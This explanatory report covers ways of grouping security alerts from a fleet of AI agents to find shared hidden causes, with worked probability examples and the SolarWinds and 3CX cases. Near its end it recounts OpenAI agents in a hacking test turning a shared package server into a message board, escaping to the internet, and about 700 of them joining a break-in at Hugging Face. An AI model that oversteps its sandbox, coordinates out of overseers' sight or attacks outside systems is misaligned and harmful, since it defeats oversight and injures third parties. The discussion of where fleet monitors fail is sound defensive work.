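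The weights are a weakness when this method is used on a fleet. The weight E reflects how often a feature matches when alerts are related, but not how often it matches when they are unrelated. Copies of one model tend to behave alike anyway, so the formula would score many of their unrelated alerts as similar.

### Clustering by root cause

Julisch argued in *Mining Alarm Clusters to Improve Alarm Handling Efficiency* that teams should handle alarms by finding and resolving their root causes. The research began when an IBM service division asked for help with detectors that raised thousands of alarms a day. Dacier and Julisch (2003) set out a procedure for this root-cause approach in a patent application, *Method, computer program element and a system for processing alarms*.

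The input is a log of past alarms, plus a hierarchy for each attribute. In the hierarchy for time, a particular Saturday belongs to "weekend", which belongs to "any day of the week". The procedure makes the alarms' descriptions gradually vaguer until one description fits enough of them:

1. Merge identical alarms and count them.
2. If one description covers at least a minimum number of alarms, output it as a cluster.
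3. If not, choose an attribute and replace all its values with the next more general ones. The usual choice is the attribute whose most common value covers the fewest alarms, because it is the main obstacle to forming a cluster.
4. Go back to step 2.

After finding a cluster, the procedure can search the remaining alarms for another. In the patent's example, one alarm concerns port 80 on a firewall and another concerns port 21 on a different machine. Both fit the description "a privileged port on a machine in the public-facing part of the network". Each alarm needs three steps of generalisation to reach that description, two for the machine and one for the port. Fewer steps mean a tighter cluster. Finding the tightest possible cluster takes too long in a large log, so the procedure looks for a good one instead.

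Dacier and Julisch clustered a month of alarms from a commercial intrusion detector. The 13 largest clusters covered 95% of the 156,380 alarms. An administrator could read the 13 cluster descriptions, identify the cause of each, and then fix a faulty configuration or filter out alarms from a harmless source. This fits a claim in the literature that a few root causes produce about 90% of alarms.

The thirteen clusters may not correspond to thirteen causes, because one fault can produce two clusters and two faults with similar symptoms can fall into the same cluster. *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* (2021) notes that the method cannot determine root causes exactly and uses similar attributes as an approximation.

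This method mainly misses small attacks. Dacier and Julisch acknowledge that an attack forms no cluster if it raises fewer alarms than the minimum. They aimed to remove the dominant causes of alarms so that the rest of the log would be easier to search, though in their example about 7,800 alarms remained. For a fleet, the method is therefore good at finding recurring benign triggers, such as a misconfigured tool that sets off the same alert in every project, but poor at finding a rare act of sabotage.

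### Linking steps by what they make possible

Different steps of one attack may have few features in common, so Ning, Cui and Reeves developed a method in 2002 that uses the meaning of each alert. *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation based on Prerequisites and Consequences* (Cui, 2002) describes it in detail. For every type of alert, an expert lists the prerequisites, which must be true for the attack to succeed, and the consequences, which may be true if it does. Software then builds a graph of the attack by linking two alerts when a consequence of the earlier one satisfies a prerequisite of the later one.

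One published graph joins twelve alerts of five kinds into a single attack. The attacker checked whether a machine ran a vulnerable service, exploited the service, opened a remote session, installed an attack program and flooded a target with traffic. Grouping the alerts by kind of behaviour would have split the attack into five groups.

Cui also conjectured that alerts with links to others are more likely to be genuine, since a random false alert rarely fits into a sequence. The experiments supported this, as limiting attention to linked alerts significantly reduced the share of false ones. But a genuine alert without links, like the one from the cryptocurrency miner at the supercomputing centre, would then get less attention.

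The rules are laborious to write and easy to get wrong. The method is also among the most demanding to run, according to Mirheidari and colleagues, because it has to compare each new alert with every other alert in the current time window. But it can connect known steps in an order nobody has seen before, whereas methods that store complete attack scenarios fail against new ones.

Correlation can fail to reconstruct an incident when an alert is missing. Ning, Xu and colleagues found in *Building Attack Scenarios through Integration of Complementary Alert Correlation Methods* that no correlation method is clearly better than the others and that all of them perform poorly when detectors miss critical attacks. In a fleet, a rule might link "the agent obtained a password it was not given" to "the agent logged in to a restricted database". If the monitor missed the first event, the login would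 look unrelated to anything else.

### Tracing cause and effect

System logs record which program started another, which files it read or wrote, and which network addresses it contacted. Software can combine these records into a causal graph, in which the nodes are programs, files and connections, and the arrows show what affected what. Rao explains that following the arrows backwards from an alert leads towards the root cause, while following them forwards shows how far the damage spread.

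*NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which tracing alerts back to their origins separates two that look alike. A front-desk employee downloads malware disguised as a PDF reader, and it starts contacting other machines in the company. The computer slows down, so the employee calls technical support, and a technician runs a diagnostic script that sends its report to a secure machine. Each program triggers an alert by making an unusual connection to another internal machine, so feature matching would probably join the two alerts. Tracing them back leads to an unfamiliar website for the malware and to the company's own software repository for the script.

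NoDoze automates this comparison:

1. It builds a graph of the events that led to an alert and the events that followed from it.
2. It scores each event by how rarely similar events have occurred in the company.
3. It spreads the scores to neighbouring events, so a program becomes more suspicious if a suspicious program started it.
4. It combines the scores into one for the whole alert, ranks the alerts, and shows analysts the most unusual part of the graph.

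NoDoze ranks alerts rather than grouping them, but its graphs can also be used to group them, because two alerts that trace back to the same unusual event probably belong to one incident.

Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on about a billion events recorded over five days at NEC Labs America. A commercial detector had raised 364 alerts, 50 of which came from simulated attacks. About one alert in seven was therefore genuine, a far higher share than in the real queues described earlier. The researchers estimated that NoDoze would remove 84% of the false alarms, leaving about 50.

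The biggest difficulty is dependency explosion. If a browser has been open all day, ordinary tracing tools treat every file it saves as dependent on every website it visited earlier. The resulting graphs grow to thousands of nodes, and most of their connections are false. NoDoze made its graphs about a hundred times smaller by pruning events that are common in the company.

Pruning by rarity could go wrong in a fleet. If someone gives every agent the same faulty instruction, reading that instruction becomes one of the most common events in the logs, and the software might discard the event that caused the alerts. A team can reduce this risk by comparing events with those from before the latest change.

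Agents also create a dependency explosion, because anything in a language model's context (the text it can see when it acts) may influence what it does next. If an agent reads forty files and then runs a forbidden command, the system log shows all forty reads but not which file prompted the command. The agent's visible reasoning may narrow this down if that reasoning is accurate.

The computing time needed for causal tracing depends on the number of alerts. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) note in *Carbon Filter* that tracing can take over a minute per alert. At one minute each, the illustrative fleet's 500 alerts a day would take a single computer a little over eight hours. The 135,000 alerts a day that the supercomputing centre once received would need 94 computers running around the clock.

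### Learning from sequences of events

DeepCASE (van Ede et al., 2022) learns which alerts occur in similar circumstances. As Ndichu and colleagues describe it, a neural network reads the events that came before an alert and learns how much attention to give each one. Another component groups sequences with similar patterns of attention, and analysts then label a whole group at once. DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by 90.53% on real company data and synthetic data.

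DeepCASE groups alerts of the same kind, which may not come from the same incident. Two unrelated break-ins months apart could end up in one group if similar events preceded them. Clustering by root cause has the same limitation over long periods. Knowing an alert's kind is enough to dismiss a recurring benign trigger, but a responder who wants to know how many agents one incident affected also needs to check when each alert occurred and what led to it.

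DeepCASE uses only one feature of each event and needs a history of events before it can group any. An attacker could also cause errors by adding events to the log. The need for history is a particular problem for a fleet of agents, because when a company replaces the model behind them, their usual sequences of actions may change, and analysts may have to label many groups again.

### The state of the research in 2025 and 2026

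Much recent work applies machine learning to causal graphs. A graph neural network represents each node as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the node's neighbours. The list for a program then reflects what started the program, what it touched and what those things did. Software can use these lists to find suspicious parts of the graph.

Ndichu and colleagues found that this is now the most extensively tested family of correlation methods, but they do not consider it ready for general use. Their table of representative studies lists eleven systems, all tested on public benchmarks or simulated attacks. Few papers measured delays, memory use or time saved for analysts at the scale of a real company. Of the listed systems, KAIROS (2024) has an AUROC of 0.99 but needs too much computing power to run easily in real time. R-CAID (2024) also scores 0.99, but drops to 0.94 when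 an attacker tries to mislead it.

*SecTracer* (2025) addresses a problem that matters more for fleets: tracing an intrusion across a network of machines. Existing tools that build causal graphs struggle with attacks that involve several machines because they do not connect records from different machines. Agents in a fleet may run in separate containers (isolated environments on shared machines) and affect one another only through a common database, a message or a file. If each container's log covers only that container, tracing will stop just before the shared cause. Giving every task, message and downloaded file an identifier that appears in all the logs would help link them.

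### Six alerts, two methods

In this invented example, a company's monitor raises six alerts in one day.

| Alert | Time | Agent | What the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | A | Read a password file |
| 2 | 10:10 | D | Read a password file |
| 3 | 10:20 | B | Sent data to an unfamiliar outside address |
| 4 | 10:25 | D | Sent data to an unfamiliar outside address |
| 5 | 10:40 | D | Deleted a large number of files |
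| 6 | 13:00 | C | Turned off a logging program |

Agents A, B and C had downloaded the same package, a bundle of ready-made code, from the company's package server that morning. Someone had tampered with the package, and it behaved differently depending on what each agent could access. Agent D never used the server. It was running an approved backup job, which logged in to a storage service, uploaded a new backup and deleted old ones.

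Suppose the company matches features with Valdes and Skinner's formula. It gives the kind of action a weight of 1 and the time a weight of 0.5. The agent gets only 0.25 because the company is looking for incidents that involve several agents. Different kinds of action score 0. Times score 1 if they are within an hour of each other and 0.5 otherwise. The threshold for joining two alerts is 0.7.

Alerts 1 and 2 have the same action and nearly the same time but different agents, so their similarity is (1 + 0.5) / 1.75 = 0.86, and the system joins them. It joins alerts 3 and 4 for the same reason. Alert 5 shares only the agent and the time with earlier alerts, so it scores 0.43 and stays separate. Alert 6 scores 0.14 and also stays separate.

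Both groups combine an effect of the tampered package with a step of the backup job. A reviewer who recognises the backup might close both groups, leaving only agent C's alert as evidence of the attack. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would add alert 5 to one of these groups but still leave alert 6 on its own.

Causal tracing starts from the program behind each alert. Alerts 1, 3 and 6 trace back to the same version of the same package, while alerts 2, 4 and 5 trace back to the scheduled backup. The alerts therefore form two groups, and the tampered package appears as a single incident.

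This result depends on detailed logs. If agent C's machine had not recorded which package started the program, alert 6 would not have been joined to the others. And if agent D had also downloaded something harmless from the package server, a trace that recorded only the server's name would have joined all six alerts. Feature matching could also have worked if every alert had listed the packages the agent had installed, but someone would have had to think of including them beforehand.

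### Summarising the summaries

Every method so far starts from an alert, so it misses any incident that no monitor flags. *Multi-Stage Attack Detection via Kill Chain State Machines* notes that long, stealthy attacks may not appear as a group of alerts. A language model can also look for patterns in agents' traces, which are mostly text, whether or not anything in them raised an alert.

In 2025, Anthropic described a method for this called hierarchical summarisation, which it developed to monitor Claude when it operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A model first summarises each interaction, then many of those summaries are summarised together, which can reveal a pattern that no single interaction shows. For example, thousands of interactions that do little except click on advertisements suggest a scheme to generate fake clicks, even though a single click is harmless.

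Each layer drops some detail. The table shows losses that would be expected from any summary, but the exact ones depend on the model and its instructions.

| Layer | What it keeps | What it is likely to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Every recorded action, result and piece of visible reasoning | Only what the system never logged |
| Summary of one interaction | The task, the main actions and anything obviously unusual | Exact commands, addresses, times, package versions and failed attempts |
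| Summary of many summaries | Patterns that appear in many interactions | Which interaction did what, exact counts, and events that happened only once or twice |

In the package example, the summary for agent A might read "installed the required packages, ran the tests and fixed an error". This is accurate but omits the package's name, so the next layer cannot recover it. The first layer's instructions should therefore require details that could connect one run to another, such as packages installed, outside addresses contacted and permissions refused. Having ordinary software copy these details from the trace would be safer still, since a language model may leave some out.

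How a team divides summaries into batches also determines which patterns it can find. A model that reads all of one agent's summaries together may find that the agent keeps testing its permissions, but it has to read summaries from different agents together to find that three of them installed the same package. A fleet that completes 100,000 runs a day produces far too many summaries for one batch, so the team may need to divide the same summaries in several ways, such as by agent, by project and by shared service.

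Every summary should link to the ones beneath it, so that reviewers can get from a suspicious pattern to the original traces. Valdes and Skinner's system similarly stored the identifiers of all the alerts in a group.

### Two ways to group wrongly

A grouping method can join unrelated alerts (a false merge) or leave related alerts apart (a false split). In the package example, feature matching made both errors. It merged alert 1 with alert 2 and split alert 1 from alerts 3 and 6.

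Counting pairs of alerts measures each error. False merges lower the share of joined pairs that belong together, and false splits lower the share of related pairs that the method joined. The six alerts form 15 pairs, of which 6 belong together, three from the package and three from the backup job.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Joined pairs that belong together | Related pairs that were joined |
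|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert separate | 6 | No pairs joined | 0 of 6 |
| Feature matching | 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| Causal tracing | 2 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Everything in one group | 1 | 6 of 15 | 6 of 6 |

Putting everything in one group shrinks the queue most, from six items to one, but it mixes an attack with a backup. Feature matching cuts the queue by a third but joins no pair correctly. A smaller queue is therefore not evidence that the grouping is right, and vendors or researchers who report only the reduction leave out the more important result, which is whether the alerts were grouped correctly.

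Large incidents dominate pair counts. An incident with 300 alerts contains 44,850 pairs, while one with three alerts contains three. A method could split the small incident completely and lose less than 0.01% of its score. It is better to score each incident separately and look at the lowest scores as well as the average.

DeepCASE's evaluation measured how often the system underestimated risk, as well as how much it reduced workload. Ndichu and colleagues report that it underestimated the risk in fewer than 0.001% of cases. That figure is useful for measuring the harm from false merges, but it has to be compared with the share of alerts that are genuine. At the supercomputing centre, where 0.01% of alerts were genuine, a system that underestimated 0.001% of all alerts could be misjudging a tenth of the genuine ones.

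Evaluating any of these methods requires alerts whose true causes are known. Rao notes that companies rarely share data on their normal operations, because it reveals how they work, so researchers often use synthetic data or simulated attacks. Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing against attacks with known steps, reporting how completely and accurately a method reconstructs them, and comparing the method with simple alert grouping. For example, a simple rule could join all alerts from the same machine within an hour. If an elaborate graph method barely beats that rule, it may not be worth using.

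A company that runs a fleet can create suitable test data more easily than most. It can give twenty agents in an isolated environment the same faulty tool, leave the other agents unchanged, and check whether the system groups the resulting alerts together and keeps other alerts out. It should also vary the fault's symptoms, since any method could easily join twenty identical alerts.

Random checks find as few errors in real groups as among closed alerts. If a group of 300 alerts contains one unrelated alert, a reviewer who opens ten at random has about a 3% chance of seeing it. Opening the alerts that fit the group least should work better, unless someone has deliberately made the unrelated alert fit.

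How strictly to group alerts depends on what the team will do with the groups. A false merge is most dangerous when reviewers close a whole group at once, because they may close a genuine alert along with the harmless ones. A false split does the most harm when they are trying to find out how far an incident has spread. A team can keep two groupings of the same alerts, a strict one for closing alerts in bulk and a looser one that shows investigators what else might be related. In the package example, the loose grouping could join all six alerts without much harm, as long as nobody could close them together.

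## Telling a shared hidden cause from coincidence

Grouping methods pick out alerts that might belong together, but a group can also form by chance or because of a harmless fault. A team with ten odd alerts from ten agents has to decide whether to look for one explanation or ten. That decision depends on how much evidence each extra alert adds, which is usually less than it seems.

### How weak evidence adds up

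In the odds form of Bayes' rule, you multiply the prior odds of an explanation by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the explanation is false. If several pieces of evidence are independent, their ratios multiply.

Suppose a hidden common cause, such as a tampered tool, has prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and makes each anomaly twice as likely. After n anomalies,

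odds = (1 / 10,000) × 2ⁿ

| Anomalies | Odds that the hidden cause exists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 to 5,000 |
| 10 | about 1 to 10 |
| 14 | about 1.6 to 1 |
| 20 | about 105 to 1 |

A reviewer who sees only one of the anomalies would put the odds of a tampered tool at 1 to 5,000 and could reasonably close it. If ten reviewers each do this, together they miss a one-in-eleven chance of finding a tampered tool, a chance high enough to easily justify an afternoon's investigation.

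The table assumes that the team checked only agents that behaved oddly, or that every agent it checked behaved oddly. In practice the anomalies come from a much larger fleet, and the agents that behaved normally are evidence too. Suppose 1% of runs look odd on an ordinary day and 2% would if the tool had been tampered with. Each normal run then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. One such run barely lowers the odds of tampering, but the ratios multiply, so a thousand lower them greatly.

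| Anomalies in 1,000 runs | Odds from the anomalies alone | Odds from all 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 to 10 | about 1 to 226,000 |
| 20 | about 105 to 1 | about 1 to 200 |
| 30 | about 107,000 to 1 | about 6 to 1 |

Ten anomalies in 1,000 runs is the normal daily rate, so it is evidence against the hidden cause. An investigator who collects odd traces without checking how many traces there were in total will often infer hidden causes that don't exist.

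### Copies of one model are poor witnesses

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the anomalies are otherwise independent, meaning that once the team knows whether the tool has been tampered with, one agent's odd behaviour does not make another's more likely. Copies of one model violate this assumption because they share weaknesses.

Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, which arises when they interview several people from the same household. If any two of N observations have correlation ρ, they are worth as much as this number of independent ones:

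effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each of N observations has variance σ², the variance of their sum has N terms of σ² and N × (N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of their average, σ² × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N. An average of N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) independent observations would have the same variance, so this is the effective number of independent observations.

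| Agents | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 5 |

With a correlation ρ of 0.05 between agents, 1,000 agents count as about 20 independent observations, and so do 100,000. That number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the fleet.

If the twenty anomalies have a correlation of 0.2, they count as about four, and the earlier odds become roughly 1 to 560 instead of 105 to 1. This estimate is rough because the formula describes averages, not likelihood ratios, but it gives an idea of how badly a simple count can mislead.

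The team should measure ρ, the correlation between agents' anomalies, on ordinary days. A common cause raises this correlation, so a team that measured ρ during an incident would treat the increase as normal and discount evidence of the shared cause.

The same limit applies to agents' opinions. If a team asks 1,000 copies of a model whether a tool looks safe and nearly all say yes, the team has learned little more than it would have by asking twenty.

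### SolarWinds: few witnesses, but independent ones

In 2020, several organisations each noticed part of one attack. Attackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. US intelligence agencies later linked the attackers to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to Krebs on Security (2021), about 18,000 users received the tainted updates, which began in March 2020. The public learned of the attack only in December.

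There were signs well before then. The security firm Volexity investigated a break-in at an American think tank in June and July. SecurityWeek reports that Volexity traced the likely infection to the think tank's SolarWinds server but did not fully understand how it had happened. *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* (Vumetric, 2020) quotes Volexity as saying it was therefore "not in a position to report the circumstances" to SolarWinds. In August, a US Commerce Department agency apparently scanned the backdoor file, but according to Krebs on Security, it was unclear what, if anything, its staff did about the result.

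The clearest sign came at Palo Alto Networks, a security company. Its research team, Unit 42, says the company's Orion server contacted an unfamiliar web domain on 29 September. Six days later the server downloaded a malicious program, which the company's software blocked. The SOC isolated the server, investigated and told SolarWinds. Unit 42 later wrote, "We thought this was an isolated incident."

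SolarWinds was also unaware that two earlier events were connected and classified both as level 0 in its response plan, according to Troutman (2024), a law firm's summary of a later court ruling. The US securities regulator argued that this showed weak controls, but the court dismissed the claim.

Suppose each of the three outside signs was ten times as likely if Orion's updates contained a backdoor as if each organisation had a separate problem. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000 for a backdoor, each organisation alone would reach odds of 1 to 1,000, while pooling the three signs would give odds of 1 to 10. These ratios are invented, and hindsight makes the signs look more alike than they did at the time. Attackers also have other reasons to break into network management servers, so some incidents involving Orion would have occurred even without a backdoor. But these organisations had different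 staff, networks and detectors, so three reports from them were stronger evidence than dozens from copies of one agent.

One specific detail can be better evidence of a shared cause than many vague anomalies. When Unit 42 searched Palo Alto Networks' records of domain lookups after the December disclosure, it found requests for the attackers' domain in every month from April to November, with a peak in July. The same search on 5 October could have shown that other networks had been contacting the domain for months. When many organisations' servers contact the same unfamiliar address, it is hard to explain as a local problem.

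Most affected organisations saw nothing dramatic happen. CISA (2020), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that the attackers had not gone on to target everyone who had the backdoor. When a hidden cause affects only some of the systems it reaches, normal behaviour in the others is weak evidence against it. The thousand normal runs in the earlier example were strong evidence only because the tampered tool would have affected all of them.

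A company that runs a fleet can compare its agents' records without outside help, but OpenAI still missed links between warning signs in the Hugging Face incident.

### A harmless cause can produce the same anomalies

Even strong evidence that incidents share a cause is not enough to conclude that the cause is an attack. A faulty software release can also make hundreds of agents misbehave in similar ways, and faulty releases are much more common than tampered tools.

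Suppose the prior probability is 1 in 100 for a faulty release and 1 in 10,000 for a tampered tool, and that either would make each anomaly twice as likely. For simplicity, assume again that the anomalies are independent and that there are no normal runs to count.

| Anomalies | Coincidence | Faulty release | Tampered tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.99% | 1.00% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 90.4% | 0.9% |
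| 20 | 0.01% | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The first ten anomalies make the tampered tool about 90 times more probable, mainly by ruling out coincidence. Its probability would then stay at about 1%, even after a million anomalies, because they are equally likely whether the tool or the release is the cause, and the release was a hundred times more probable to begin with.

What the team needs is evidence that the two causes predict differently.

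| Evidence | Suggests a faulty release | Suggests a harmful cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Each agent's anomalies start when it receives the release | Anomalies start before the release, or mostly when few reviewers are on duty |
| Content | Crashes, repeated attempts and garbled output | Steps that depend on one another, such as finding a password and then using it |
| Who benefits | The effects are scattered and help nobody | The effects all give one party access, money or less supervision |
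| What persists after a fix | Anomalies stop when the team withdraws the release | Anomalies continue or come back in another form |

Suppose the team withdraws the release and the anomalies continue. The team might expect this 5% of the time if the release was at fault, because some agents may keep a copy of it, and 90% of the time if the cause was a tampered tool elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is 18, which changes the odds of tampering against a faulty release from 1 to 100 to about 1 to 6. If the logs also show anomalies from two days before the release, and that is ten times as likely under tampering, the odds become almost 2 to 1. Even a million more similar anomalies could not have shifted the odds this way. However, a mistake in the company's record of which agents had which version could explain both observations, and then multiplying the ratios would exaggerate the evidence.

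The team can learn more from a withdrawal by withdrawing the release from only a random half of the agents. If the anomalies stop in that half and continue in the other, the release is responsible. The random split guards against the possibility that the anomalies were about to stop anyway.

Anomalies that start with a release and stop when it is withdrawn could come from a bug or from an attacker who tampered with the release at the supplier. The SolarWinds backdoor, for example, arrived in a regular update, and withdrawing that update would have removed it. To tell which it is, someone has to examine what the release does and compare it with the source code its developers meant to ship.

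Evidence about who benefits is the easiest to overrate. A bug in a permission check can give hundreds of agents access to a valuable database without anyone planning it. Evidence about who benefits is stronger when several different faults all help the same party.

### 3CX: many reports of one alert

3CX makes business phone software and has more than 600,000 customers. On 22 March 2023, detectors from the security company SentinelOne began to flag 3CX's desktop app in large numbers (SentinelOne, 2023). That day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone saw the same problem with other antivirus products. The alert listed signs of an attack, including code the app injected into another program's memory.

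Creative Collaboration's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious, but took no action* (2023), a repost of an Ars Technica report, describes what followed. Other customers replied that the same detector had given them the same warning about the same version of the app. They soon decided it was a false positive and created exceptions so the app could run. More reports arrived over the next few days. On 28 March, one customer who had added the exception wrote that they did not like "defaulting to trust" at a time of supply chain attacks. A 3CX support employee told customers to contact SentinelOne. About a day later, the security company CrowdStrike reported that the app was malicious. A group linked to North Korea had tampered with it.

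The customers' theory was reasonable at first, because detectors often misfire on new versions of legitimate software. But the later reports supported neither side. Once the detector had flagged the file for one customer, it would almost certainly flag it on other machines, whether the file was malicious or the detector was faulty, so each later report had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The customers' agreement also added almost no evidence, since they were all interpreting the same alert.

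In *Comment*, Ullrich contrasts this with another burst of alerts in the same week, when Microsoft's Defender flagged harmless Zoom links. Both bursts involved many users and one product, but only one came from an attack.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that staff had tested the app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines. In the interview, which Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) quotes, Galea said that the site gave the "all clear" and that a second check a few days later had the same result. SentinelOne's behavioural alerts, however, came from what the app did when it ran. File scanning works best for malware that someone has already identified, and a newly tampered app could easily pass. The clean result was therefore weak evidence that the app was safe, and repeating the check added almost no further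 evidence.

The customer's original question would have been a better test, because two companies' detectors are unlikely to have the same glitch at the same time. Products from Sophos and ESET also flagged the app, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. If an unrelated product had a 50% chance of flagging real malware and a 5% chance of sharing a glitch, one alert from it would have multiplied the odds of real malware by ten.

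Timing would have been less reliable here, because Elastic, another security company, found that alerts could appear about seven days late. A customer whose first alert came a week after an update might well have blamed something that changed that morning, such as the detector.

The company now collects such warnings in one forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where customers post them and staff pass them to the detector's maker. In one later thread, *False positive EDR System Alert*, staff closed a case as a false positive because the customer had sent no update and nobody else had reported anything similar. A lack of similar reports is good evidence against a tampered release if many customers run the same version with the same detector, but it is poor evidence against an attack on one customer.

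### Clusters that arise by chance

Even without any common cause, harmless anomalies sometimes bunch together. Suppose a service averages 2 harmless anomalies a day, and each occurs independently of the others. The daily count then follows a Poisson distribution, and

chance of 8 or more = 1 − Σ (e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!) for k from 0 to 7 ≈ 0.0011

That is about one day in 900. The engineer responsible for that service sees such a day once every two and a half years and has good reason to investigate. But someone who watches 1,000 such services sees about one such cluster every day. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, because the more places one looks, the more often chance produces something striking.

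A dashboard that always shows the last 24 hours can also include clusters that cross midnight, which a calendar-day count splits between two days. By a standard approximation, the dashboard's count would reach 8 about five times as often as the calendar-day count.

Raising the threshold removes most false clusters but makes real ones harder to detect. In the table, the real cause adds an average of 6 anomalies a day to one service.

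| Anomalies needed for an alert | False clusters a year in 1,000 services | Chance of detecting the real cause on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400 | 55% |
| 10 | 17 | 28% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 11% |

A cause that lasts for weeks would still probably cross the highest threshold at some point. One that lasts an afternoon probably would not.

### Scan statistics

Public health departments have the same difficulty when they look for outbreaks. Across hundreds of neighbourhoods and dozens of weeks, some neighbourhoods will have unusually many cases in some weeks by chance. Many departments use scan statistics, which search every combination of place and period for the most surprising cluster and then correct for having searched so many. Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, developed the best-known version for maps in the 1990s.

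For a fleet, the places would be groups of agents or services that share something, such as a model version, a tool or a set of instructions. The method could work as follows:

1. Before looking at the day's data, the team lists the groups and time periods to search.
2. Software compares the number of anomalies in each, c, with the number expected, e. If c is larger than e, the score is c × ln(c/e) − (c − e), which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.
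3. The software keeps the highest score.
4. It simulates 999 days on which only chance is at work, searches each one in the same way and keeps the highest score from each.
5. If fewer than ten of the simulated days match or beat the real score, chance alone would produce such a score on at most about 1% of days.

The same search runs on each simulated day, so the simulated highest counts also reflect the number of places searched. With 1,000 services averaging 2 anomalies a day each, the highest daily count reaches 8 on about two days in three, so a count of 8 is unremarkable. It would reach 12 about once in two years.

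Scanning groups can also reveal a cause that is too weak to see in any one service. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 services use the same package, and a fault in it doubles their average from 2 anomalies a day to 4. On a typical day, only about two of the 40 would reach 8 anomalies, and about one of the other 960 would do so by chance. Together, though, the 40 would have around 160 anomalies instead of the expected 80. The group's score would be about 31, compared with 11.5 for a single service with 12 anomalies.

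The team has to choose the groups in advance. Someone who sees 15 strange alerts and then looks for something the agents have in common will nearly always find it, because any 15 agents share dozens of tools, files and settings.

The scan will also give too many false alarms if harmless anomalies arrive in clumps that the simulated days don't include, as when one confused agent retries and raises five alerts in a row. The team could partly solve this by replacing the simulated days with records of past days that turned out to be harmless, if it has enough of them. A scan can only show that chance is an unlikely explanation, so the faulty package in this example would get the same score whether a bug or an attacker had caused the fault.

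### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of technical failures led many people to suspect a coordinated attack. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the failures and the reasons the organisations gave for them.

| Date | Organisation | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that the company began to install in the summer |
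| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A system outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | A network that went offline during scheduled maintenance |

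The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Here & Now's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026) also found no evidence of a connection.

Whether seven outages in a week is surprising depends on how many organisations would have made the news. Suppose there are 500 such organisations. If each has a newsworthy outage every two years on average, a typical week has about five, and seven or more occur in about one week in five. If each has one every four years, a week with seven or more occurs about once in 20 months. People also singled out this week because it was bad, rather than choosing it in advance. After the first large failures, journalists were probably more willing to report smaller ones, such as sign-in problems at a hotel chain.

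A simple count leaves out severity. The aviation failure caused the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years, which would have been remarkable in any week. But its rarity is not evidence that it shares a cause with six other events.

The reasons organisations gave for their incidents are better evidence than the number of incidents. Investigators at SolarWinds' customers kept arriving at the same product and could not explain how the attackers had got in. In November 2026, several organisations described specific faults in unrelated systems. Denials of a link deserve less weight, because an organisation can honestly report that it found no link when the evidence of one is in another organisation's logs. The reasons given for United, Marriott and the aviation network are also too vague to rule much out. Still, separate accidents are the most likely explanation for most of the incidents.

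A harmless shared influence may explain some of the outages. AI tools had recently found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that systems had failed to restart after this patching, including at the National Security Agency. The PHP fixes are a poor explanation for Microsoft's outage, because the company began installing its faulty fix in the summer, before the PHP warning in October. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, suggests that the outages are probably unconnected but that the vulnerabilities they reveal might be connected.

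There was also a real attack that month. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that someone broke into an unclassified CIA system for collecting public information, according to a person familiar with the incident. The break-in is little reason to think the outages were attacks too, and their innocent explanations don't make it less serious.

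## What happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The outages of November 2026 looked connected but probably were not. Between late May and mid-July of that year, OpenAI staff noticed several signs of a single growing problem, but each group dealt separately with what it saw. Meanwhile, about 700 of the company's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. The account of signals and decisions below comes mainly from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident. All times are in UTC.

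### The test and the shared server

ExploitGym tests whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

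The agents still had to install ordinary software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package server running Artifactory. Many agents shared the same login to it. Nearly every sign in the following weeks appeared on or near this server.

### Late May: agents leave each other notes

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on the package server asking whether any other agent had the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

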